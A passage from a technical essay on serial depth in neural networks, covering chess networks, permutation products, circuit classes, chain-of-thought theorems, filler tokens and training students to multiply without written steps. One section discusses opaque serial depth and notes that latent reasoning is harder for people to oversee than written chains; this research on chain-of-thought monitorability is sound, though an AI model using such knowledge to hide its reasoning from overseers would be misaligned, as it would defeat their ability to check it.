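Nearly all the improvement came from learning how moves change the board, and good future moves added little. This suggests that the best-move target had left out something useful. An ordinary transformer that generated the same future sequence from left to right reached only 27.4%, so the richer target also needed a suitable training method. Adding layers helped the diffusion model considerably, and adding rounds of revision helped modestly.

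The paper also reports that the model beat a conventional student with search by over 500 points, but the search was unusually poor. Adding 100 simulations raised the student's rating by only 2 points, whereas 400 simulations added 566 to Leela's policy network. The search relied on a value network that played at only 1,078 Elo by itself, so this result is little evidence that the diffusion model could replace a good search.

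Results from language models are more mixed. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either best moves or lines of four to six moves, counting both sides. After reinforcement learning, the two versions performed about equally well on chess questions, but the best-move version more often gave reasoning that didn't fit the move it chose.

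### Longer mates and look-ahead inside a network

Forced mates provide a more direct test of how far ahead a network can calculate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4, a 15-layer Leela network, without search on mate puzzles of five lengths. It used 20,000 puzzles for each of the four shortest lengths and 5,000 for the longest.

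| Length of forced mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% |

A mate in five involves nine moves counting both sides, so we would expect this decline if the network had too few sequential steps. Longer puzzles also give the network more chances to err, but even if it had to find all five moves and was right 97% of the time on each, it would solve 86% of the puzzles, whereas BT4 solved 70.7%. Long mates are probably rarer in training and may involve less obvious moves, which could also explain the decline. Lin and colleagues tested only one network, so the results don't separate the effect of depth from those of capacity or data.

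Some failures don't come from a lack of depth. In one position, BT4 gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues changed features inside the network, observed the effect on its output, and traced the error to too much weight on defence around one pawn. A short search usually fixes such mistakes. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position where an earlier Leela network missed a mate in two that began with a queen sacrifice, but its search found the mate after examining 15 positions. In another position, even the search missed a mate in five.

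Some evidence suggests that these networks perform part of a search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported signs of planning in a Leela network. Lin and colleagues later traced a more complete chain of planning in BT4 and found that it evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so it might find the right line and still play a different move.

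A network can compare many candidate moves in parallel without using more layers. This helps less in a single long line, where each reply depends on the move before it. In such a line, the network must either recognise the pattern or follow the moves in order, using only 15 layers.

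## Long products of permutations and the limits of serial depth

The chess network BT4 solved fewer puzzles as the forced mates got longer, but having too few layers was only one possible reason. Multiplying a long list of permutations is a cleaner test of serial depth, because each step requires almost no knowledge beyond a small multiplication table.

### One product, two methods

The permutation 23145 of five objects sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leaves 4 and 5 where they are. To multiply two permutations, one applies the first and then the second. Take the list 23145, 12453, 32541, 14352. A model can work through it by writing down a running product:

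1. Start with 23145.
2. Apply 12453, which gives 24153.
3. Apply 32541, which gives 24315.
4. Apply 14352, which gives 45312.

Each step uses only the latest product and the next permutation on the list. A model that can do one step reliably can therefore multiply a list of any length, as long as it writes down the new product after each permutation.

The other method is to multiply in a balanced tree. The first two permutations multiply to 24153 and the last two to 34251, which two processors could compute at the same time. Multiplying the two results gives 45312 again. This takes two rounds instead of three successive multiplications. Eight permutations take three rounds, 1,024 take ten and a million take 20. A tree needs about log₂ n rounds for n permutations, though it still takes n − 1 multiplications.

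The order of the list matters, since swapping the two halves in the example would give 15432. Adding numbers on a clock face is easier because order makes no difference, so counting how often each number appears is enough.

### Circuits and two classes of problem

Theorists study depth by modeling a computer as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

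Each input length has its own circuit, and theorists sort problems by how the circuits grow as inputs get longer. All three classes in the table allow only polynomial size, meaning at most about nˢ gates for inputs of length n, where s is fixed.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Problems it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two n-bit numbers |
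| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Fixed | Counting, sorting, multiplication, division |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Grows like log n | Multiplying n permutations, evaluating logical formulas |

Everything in AC0 is also in TC0, and everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Permutation products are in NC1 because a small fixed circuit can multiply one pair, and the balanced tree needs only about log₂ n rounds of pairs.

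David Barrington proved in 1989 that any problem in NC1 can be written as a long product of permutations, so computing these products is as hard as any problem in the class. If a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could compute them, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

### Why one forward pass is shallow

At each position in a text, a transformer layer's attention step compares the position with the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. A small network then processes the result. Most of this is arithmetic on short numbers, but the average may add up values from thousands of positions.

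Majority gates can compute that sum. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate tests whether at least k of its n real inputs are 1. A row of n such gates, one for each k, counts the 1s in a single step, and adding n numbers is a more elaborate form of counting. One layer therefore becomes a circuit that gets wider as the text gets longer, but no deeper. Sixty layers make the circuit 60 times as deep, which is still a fixed depth.

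William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass lies in TC0 if the network stores its numbers with about log n bits. Written steps remove the limit, because each new token starts another pass that can build on the last. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a fixed-depth transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit of T gates. To multiply n permutations, it needs a number of steps proportional to n.

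### Theorems and conjectures

Some of these conclusions depend on the unproved separation of TC0 from NC1, while others don't.

| Conclusion | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| One pass with log n-bit numbers lies in TC0 | None |
| With enough written steps, a transformer can multiply any list of permutations | None |
| One pass with a fixed number of bits lies in AC0 and cannot multiply long lists of permutations | None |
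| One pass cannot compose a long enough sequence of functions | None |
| One pass with log n-bit numbers cannot multiply every long list | TC0 and NC1 differ |
| On random lists of even permutations, it can only guess | TC0 and NC1 differ, in a slightly stronger form |

The AC0 result, also by Li and colleagues, seems the most useful because real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers however long the text is. It also implies that one pass cannot find the parity of a long string of bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). Yet in *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers to do this in one pass on strings of 8 to 256 bits, and 15 of 18 runs succeeded almost perfectly. The theorem is correct, but the limit it implies evidently appears only in longer strings.

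The same is true of function composition, where a prompt lists several functions and the model must apply them in order, so that each result determines what to look up next. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, describes a bound that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024. A transformer with L layers, H attention heads of dimension d and p-bit numbers cannot compose L functions if

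H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. For a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the left side is 57,344, and Kurtulush calculates that the bound applies only to prompts whose length is a number with about 10³⁴ digits. Even a one-layer model of the same width would need a prompt of about 10⁷⁶ tokens.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results assume. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It said that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for formulas with n variables, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √(log n), which eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any such c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists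 results that relied on the hypothesis, such as lower bounds on the time needed to find large groups of mutually connected points in a network.

None of the conclusions in the table rested on the hypothesis, which was about total running time. Whether TC0 and NC1 are separate is a question about how far polynomial-size circuits can work in parallel, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't settle whether a shallow circuit can multiply permutations. He and colleagues listed the separation as open in September 2026 and named it as their only unproved assumption, and the October result did not settle it. Researchers have sometimes used fast algorithms for problems like 3-SAT to prove that certain circuits are weak, so the new methods might eventually help, but those proofs concerned much harder problems than multiplying permutations.

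### The ceiling of a task

A theorem that every shallow circuit fails on some input isn't much of a practical worry if the circuit fails on one input in a billion. He and colleagues therefore study average accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it:

shallow(d, s) = the maximum of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ

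Here x is a random input of length n and y(x) is the correct answer. The limits d and s must stay fixed as n grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers.

The experiments use four sets of elements to multiply. Guessing is right 1 time in 60 for three of them and 1 time in 120 for the fourth, the set of all permutations.

| Elements | Ceiling for long lists | Reason |
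|---|---|---|
| Numbers on a 60-hour clock | 1 | Counting is enough |
| A set of 60 called A₄ × Z₅, in which order matters | 1 | A shallow circuit exists but is harder to find |
| All 120 permutations of five objects | 1/60 | Counting reveals whether the answer is an even or odd permutation, which halves the options |
| The 60 even permutations | 1/60 | Only guessing is left |

An even permutation is one that an even number of swaps can produce. The last two ceilings assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof for even permutations shows that any circuit better than guessing on random lists could be used to solve every list. To disguise a list g₁, …, gₙ, choose random even permutations h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with

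hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

where h⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes h. When the new list is multiplied out, each hᵢ inside it cancels against the hᵢ⁻¹ that follows, and only h₀⁻¹ and hₙ at the two ends remain to be undone. The disguised list is completely random, whatever the original was, so the circuit keeps its small advantage. Many disguised copies, run side by side, produce a pattern of answers that identifies the correct one. The combined circuit is still shallow, so it would put the whole problem in TC0.

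He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains of thought, which they call Necessity, Depth and Locality. The Necessity theorem covers a model whose chain is replaced, before it answers, by text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained. Such a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. They prove this by showing that nothing the model computed while writing the chain can still affect the answer. The answer comes from a shallow rule for producing the replacement text, followed by one forward pass, and two shallow circuits run in sequence still form a shallow circuit.

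The same limit applies to a distilled student that answers in one pass, or in any fixed number of passes, regardless of its teacher, data or training target.

The Depth theorem rules out writing the chain all at once. Let η be the average distance between the chains that a model really writes and those that some shallow process produces, where 0 means that the two distributions are identical and 1 that they never overlap. Then

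model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

To prove this, we replace the model's chain with the imitation. This changes accuracy by at most η, and by the Necessity theorem the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If a model multiplies 95% of long random lists correctly, the distance η between its chains and a shallow imitation of them must be at least 0.93. A student therefore can't compress this reasoning into a fixed number of tokens, even if the result looks plausible.

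The Locality theorem applies when the chain ends and the model gives its answer in one shallow forward pass. Some shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, so all the serial work happens in the chain.

### Transformers trained on permutation products

He and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that multiplied even permutations. Four-layer networks that wrote out the running product answered every test list correctly at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the running product with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

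Other networks had to answer in one pass. During training they received the correct running product at every position, which is more supervision than the final answer alone. The table gives the longest stretch of a list over which they computed the running product correctly at least 90% of the time at every position.

| Layers | Permutations tracked | Performance on whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | Collapsed at 16 permutations |
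| 4 | About 30 | Collapsed at 64 |
| 8 | About 110 | Still 88.6% correct at 64 |

Networks with two or four layers did not track more permutations when the lists were longer, as one would expect if depth were the limit. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of permutations a network could track. A two-layer network that multiplied only pairs could track only four permutations, so these networks evidently combined more than two per layer. The figure for eight layers may be too low, because the comparison stopped at lists of 128.

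Several other failures had nothing to do with depth. Networks trained only on the final answer never did better than guessing, even on lists of eight clock numbers, which similar networks solved when given the running totals. A tree of subquestions usually supplies only the final answer as a training target. The student in the 2018 iterated amplification experiments also learned from final answers, but its curriculum included the easier questions that the harder ones built on.

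He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write only every second running product, or fewer, and none did better than guessing. They present this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the list also grows with the input, and it failed too. A four-layer network can track about 30 permutations in one pass, so it had more than enough layers to combine two more at each step. Training must therefore have failed to find a solution that existed. Training also fell short on A₄ × Z₅, where one-pass networks reached 25% on lists of 128 although the ceiling is 100%.

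### Reasoning models without their chains

The researchers then gave the permutation task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing it in words as a series of rotations of an object. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model solved 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. When filler replaced the reasoning, no model scored above 3%.

Depth can't explain that drop, since four permutations take only two rounds of multiplication. The models also lost their accuracy on clock numbers and A₄ × Z₅, where the ceiling is 100%, so they depended on their chains even where a one-pass solution exists. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on those tasks and report that this expectation failed.

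They also found large losses on mathematics benchmarks. They let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, replaced the chains with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four lost between 52 and 60 percentage points and scored only 13% to 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for school students, and 69 on the 2025 AIME.

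Nobody knows how accurate a model could be on these benchmarks without a chain of thought. The losses in accuracy therefore measure how much these models rely on their chains, which may be more than the problems require. The models had learned to answer after reasoning and had little or no practice answering after filler, so a student trained to answer directly might keep more of the accuracy.

Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed the models' accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens was about as harmful as deleting the chain. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chains on the 2024 AIME, it scored 33%, and 38% of those halves already contained the correct answer. In most cases, the final pass probably just copied an answer already stated in the chain.

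### A tree of calls against one pass

An amplified system gets its depth from the text that passes between forward passes. Take a tree with four levels of calls, where each call writes 200 tokens and the model has 60 layers. One call runs the network 200 times in a row, which is 12,000 layers. A path from the top call to the bottom and back goes through four calls, so its length is up to

4 × 200 × 60 = 48,000 layers

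A student that answers in a single pass has a serial depth of 60. The figure of 48,000 for a chain of tokens is a maximum, since many tokens in the chain don't depend on the one before.

Adding branches increases the total amount of work but doesn't lengthen this path, provided that each call sends out all its subquestions at once:

| Subquestions per call | Calls in the tree | Total layers run | Longest path |
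|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 480,000 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 13,332,000 | 48,000 |

Three branches that run in parallel finish when the slowest one does, and none of them can use the others' results. They can look up more facts or try more approaches, which a wider student might also do in parallel. If a call instead waits for one answer before writing the next subquestion, the branches form a single chain. A tree of 40 calls where each call depends on the previous one has a path of 480,000 layers. Permutation powering worked this way because the answer to the first subquestion became part of the second.

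### How much a fixed depth can do

Comparing 48,000 with 60 exaggerates the student's handicap on permutation products. Suppose the tree has three subquestions per call and a running product takes one token. The 27 calls at the bottom can then multiply about 5,400 permutations, and the calls above combine their results. A balanced tree of multiplications would need 13 rounds for the same list. If one layer can do one round, 60 layers are far more than enough, even for a million permutations, which would need 20 rounds.

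The theorems imply that a network of fixed depth must fail on long enough lists, but those lists may be longer than any that people would use. Asymptotic speedups can also be irrelevant in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm is plain exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than exhaustive search, but no faster on any formula that a computer could store.

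A network can also reduce its depth by increasing its size. A lookup table of every possible answer is very shallow, but for lists of only eight even permutations it would need 60⁸ entries, or about 168 trillion. A more practical table covers only pairs, has 3,600 entries, and multiplies 64 permutations in six rounds. A table for groups of four has about 13 million entries and needs three rounds. A student with more capacity may therefore need fewer layers.

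Serial depth should matter most for tasks with no known shortcut of this sort. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general, although an ordinary computer can solve it in a reasonable number of steps.

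Many real questions may need few steps. Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems but at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which mostly tested knowledge. The models may have seen some of the multiple-choice questions in training, so memory could explain part of their success with direct answers.

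The mathematics result is also weaker evidence for a depth limit than it appears. One of the two sets consists of school problems that take two to eight steps, fewer than the models' 28 to 64 layers. Without written steps, the models solved only 14% to 40% of these problems. Each arithmetic step may take several layers, or the models may never have learned to do the steps internally.

### Measuring depth in real models

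Counting layers is a crude measure because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable output and the next. They break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and count those on the longest path. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their totals added in a second step.

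For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculated these upper bounds:

| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The true depths could be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest one. For the largest model the formula is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the text length, so doubling the text adds only 20.

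A designer can add capacity to a student without adding depth. For example, an automatic version of the calculation gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but only 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. The comparison is uneven, because the larger design had just 28 layers and the calculation assumed a short text.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

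depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, one pass has a depth of about 5,160. The longest path through the four-level tree contains 800 passes, so on this measure the tree has a depth of about 4.1 million, still 800 times the student's. But the tree's opaque depth is no greater than that of one pass, because readable text separates the passes. Redwood Research makes the same point about groups of agents that communicate in text.

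### Adding depth without text

A designer who wants a deeper student without a written chain has three main options. The simplest is to add layers, which also adds weights to store and train. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so it gains depth without gaining weights. In continuous latent reasoning, the network feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Meta's COCONUT is an early example.

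| Student | Layers in series before readable output |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass | 60 |
| 120 layers, one pass | 120 |
| 60 layers, looped 10 times | 600 |
| 60 layers, 200 latent steps | 12,000 |

He and colleagues show that their theorems cover these designs too. If the number of loops or latent steps is fixed in advance, the computation is still a shallow circuit, so the ceiling applies. To exceed it, a model needs a number of steps that grows with the length of the input. The ceiling also applies to models that revise a full draft in a fixed number of rounds, such as the chess diffusion model, which used 20.

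A latent step can pass on far more information than a single token, so a student might need fewer latent steps than tokens. But each step still takes a forward pass, so a student with 200 latent steps would be little faster than one that writes 200 tokens. The extra depth reduces the speed gained from distillation.

Latent reasoning is also harder to oversee. People can read at least part of a tree of subquestions or a written chain of reasoning, but they can't directly read a list of internal numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore want AI systems to have high serial depth overall but low opaque depth. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000, and expects that latent reasoning would multiply that figure many times.

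### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, give a model extra positions before it answers. The network processes these positions at once, so it can do more calculations in parallel. They don't allow a longer sequence of steps, because the filler is fixed in advance and no result from the top layer returns to the bottom. If a model must work out 17 × 23 and 31 × 12 and then add them, filler may give it more capacity for the two multiplications, but it must still do the addition after both, within the same stack of layers.

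Some language models answer more accurately when given filler tokens or repeats of the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt made models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. Counting to 300 before the answer raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised the model's score from 47% to 59%. With 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 91% of the competition problems, so filler gave only a small part of the improvement that written reasoning gives.

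The gains were largest in arithmetic, where parts of an expression can often be computed in parallel, although Greenblatt did not establish whether arithmetic explains all of them. Most of the older and weaker models gained little or nothing. The arithmetic accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose to 68% when the problem appeared ten times. Both methods add positions without adding depth, so the filler itself must have caused the drop.

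## Multiplication with the written steps removed

A network can have enough layers to compute an answer and still not learn to do so. Multiplication is a good test because shallow circuits can multiply, so no theorem about depth rules out success. Yet small transformers trained only on questions and answers usually fail once both numbers have four or five digits. A network of the same size can succeed if it first learns to write out the steps and the trainer then gradually removes them.

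### Deleting the working in stages

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call this method stepwise internalisation. They illustrate it with 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The model reads and writes every number with its lowest digit first, so it receives 21 × 43 and learns to write 84 + 063 and then the answer, 804. Each stage deletes one more symbol from the start of the working:

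| Stage | Working still written | What the model must now do internally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | Add the two partial products |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | Also work out 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | Also work out 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | Nothing new |
| 4 | 6 3 | Also shift the second product by one place |
| 5 | 3 | Also work out 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 6 | None | Also work out 1 × 3 = 3 |

The middle digit of the answer comes from 4 + 6 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1 into the hundreds. The written steps never included that carry, even at stage 0, and by stage 6 they no longer include the 4 and the 6 either.

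If x is the question, y the answer and z₁, …, zₘ the symbols of the working, the loss after removing s symbols is

L = −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

When s reaches m, the training examples are the same as in answers-only training, but the model's weights already do most of the calculation. Starting weights also mattered in the earlier image experiments, where a student copied an identical teacher almost perfectly only if it started close enough to the teacher's weights.

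The procedure is delicate. Deng and colleagues removed eight symbols per pass through the training data, and training failed to converge when they removed sixteen. They also had to reset the optimiser after each removal, and occasionally removed extra symbols early to make the next stage less abrupt. Removing symbols from the end of the working gave much worse results than removing them from the start. Even with these precautions, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded while another that differed only in its random seed failed.

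### Accuracy by number of digits

An earlier method trained the student on its teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher that wrote out its working. They trained one network to predict some of the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. These states came from lower layers early in the working and from higher layers later on. A second network turned the predictions into an answer. They then trained the two networks together on answers, which let the internal steps diverge from the teacher's.

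The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Symbols of working | Answers only | Hidden states (2023) | Stepwise (2024) | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | | 99% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the stepwise student was about as accurate as the model that wrote out its working, and 11 times faster. It still wrote the answer one digit at a time, using one forward pass for each of up to 18 digits. But it had lost more than 90% of the forward passes that the written working provides.

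Twelve layers are evidently enough for five-digit multiplication, since stepwise internalisation brought a 12-layer network to 95%. In 2023, an earlier training method had brought the same network to only 10% and a 24-layer network to 96%. The researchers suggested that the smaller network had too few layers for the calculation, but the later result points to the training method instead.

The model failed at 11-digit multiplication when all the written steps were removed. A model that kept some of the steps got more than 70% of these problems right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, but they did not try a larger network, and unstable training could also be the cause.

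### School word problems

The method kept less of the benefit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words:

| Model | Answers only | Hidden states | Stepwise | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28% | | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38% | | 51% | 68% |

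On word problems, stepwise internalisation preserved about 61% of the gain from written working in GPT-2 Small and 43% in Mistral, but only 7% in Phi-3. A likely reason for the losses is that each word problem calls for its own sequence of steps, while every multiplication uses the same procedure. A student therefore sees far fewer examples of any one sequence, even with 378,000 training problems. The length of the working can't explain the losses, because the median test problem had 24 symbols of working, a tenth of what nine-digit multiplication needs. Nobody has explained why Phi-3 did so much worse than Mistral.

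Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, returned to hidden states and trained students to match compressed statistics of the teacher's entire reasoning. On mathematical problems, their Llama and Qwen students approached the accuracy of written reasoning and beat earlier methods of this kind, though Solgi and colleagues note that such methods still often fall short of written reasoning.

### Why training on answers stalls

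Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside networks that had and had not learned to multiply. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counting from the lowest. Each digit of the answer comes from a running value:

vₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + ⌊vₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

where the sum covers all pairs with i + j = k and the last term is the carry. The digit to write is the remainder when vₖ is divided by 10. For 12 × 34, the running values are 8, 10 and 4, which give the digits 8, 0 and 4. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right needs four digit products and a carry that depends on six more.

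Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. With stepwise internalisation, it got every test problem right. Trained on answers alone, it got about 1% right, and so did a 12-layer network. The answers-only network quickly learned the answer's two lowest digits and its highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, however long training continued.

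The first layer of the successful network multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. In the failed network, changing one of the lower digits in the question often had little effect on the middle digits of the answer, even though it should have changed them.

To repair the failure, the researchers attached small extra outputs to the second layer and trained them to predict the running value at each digit. If uₖ is such a prediction, the loss became

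L = L_answer + λ · ⅛ Σ (uₖ − vₖ)²

with λ setting the weight of the new term. Accuracy rose to 99%, although the network never trained on any written working. Two layers had therefore been deep enough and large enough all along. What the answers-only network had lacked was a signal about the intermediate values.

More data and larger models help somewhat. GPT-2 Small, with ten times as many training problems, reached 29% on four-digit numbers when trained on answers alone, and GPT-2 Medium reached 76%. But GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, reached only 34%, so increasing model size did not reliably improve accuracy.

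Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training doesn't lead transformers to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) counters that the distances arise only because transformers read numbers as a single line of symbols. If the designer arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. This is a fair criticism of Bai and colleagues' explanation, but the grid also gives the model the decomposition that the answers-only network did not learn.

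### Parity and the limits of learning from answers

A simpler task shows how answers can be nearly useless for training. Each input is a string of d bits, and a secret set of d/2 positions stays the same for every string. The answer is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, which is called their parity. With eight bits and secret positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, the string 10110101 has the bits 0, 1, 0 and 1 in those positions, so the answer is even.

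For any set of positions S, let χ_S(x) be 1 if the string x has an even number of 1s in S, and −1 if it has an odd number. For two different sets S and T,

average of χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) over all strings = 0

A network that has found 15 of the 16 secret positions and uses only those gets exactly half of the answers right, the same as a network that guesses. Training improves a network through many small changes, each of which should reduce the loss slightly, but here finding most of the positions doesn't reduce the loss. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 positions from 32 bits.

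Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, combined earlier negative results with a positive one. Without intermediate labels, a network trained by gradient descent does little better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d. A few dozen 32-bit strings with their answers are usually enough to identify the secret set by solving linear equations, but gradient descent can't use that information efficiently.

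Now suppose the trainer also labels the parities of smaller groups. In the example above, positions 2 and 3 contain an odd number of 1s, as do positions 5 and 8, so the four positions together contain an even number. With 32 bits, each of the first labels depends on one of only 496 possible pairs of positions, and each later label depends on two earlier labels. Wies and colleagues proved that, with these labels, a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the task in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d.

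The proof extends to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, with the output of each gate in a circuit serving as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these problems from answers alone.

In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned nothing about 32-bit parity after more than two million training steps on final answers alone. When it was also given labels for the intermediate steps, it learned the task easily. A network of that size should be able to represent the solution, because He and colleagues' four-layer transformers computed the parity of whole strings of up to 256 bits in a single pass.

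Similarly, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if the trainer supplies the correct intermediate parities at every step.

Wies and colleagues' negative result for parity applies only to gradient descent that uses all the data in every update. Other researchers have shown that updates on individual examples can succeed from specially designed starting weights. The positive results concern networks that write out the intermediate parities before answering, so they don't show that a student could learn to leave those steps out.

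Language models that solve such tasks in writing don't seem to work out the answer in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve parity problems by counting digits in a chain of thought, then tried to predict the final answer from its hidden states. Their predictions were right about half the time before the last digit, no better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time after it. Without written steps, the models they tested scored close to chance.

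### What each kind of supervision costs

A trainer who has more than final answers can use the extra material in several ways:

| Training target | What the trainer needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | One answer per question | Training may never find the solution |
| Rationale as a second output | A written explanation for each question | Longer targets, and the student may not use the explanation when it answers |
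| Subanswers as separate questions | Answers to many easier questions | The mix of easy and hard questions must be right |
| Working removed in stages | Full working for each question | Many rounds of unstable training |
| Intermediate values in hidden layers | Exact values, and a place in the network to attach them | The trainer must already know how to solve the task |

After training, all five kinds of student can answer without writing out the steps. A student that still writes them out is usually easier to train but uses more computation for each answer.

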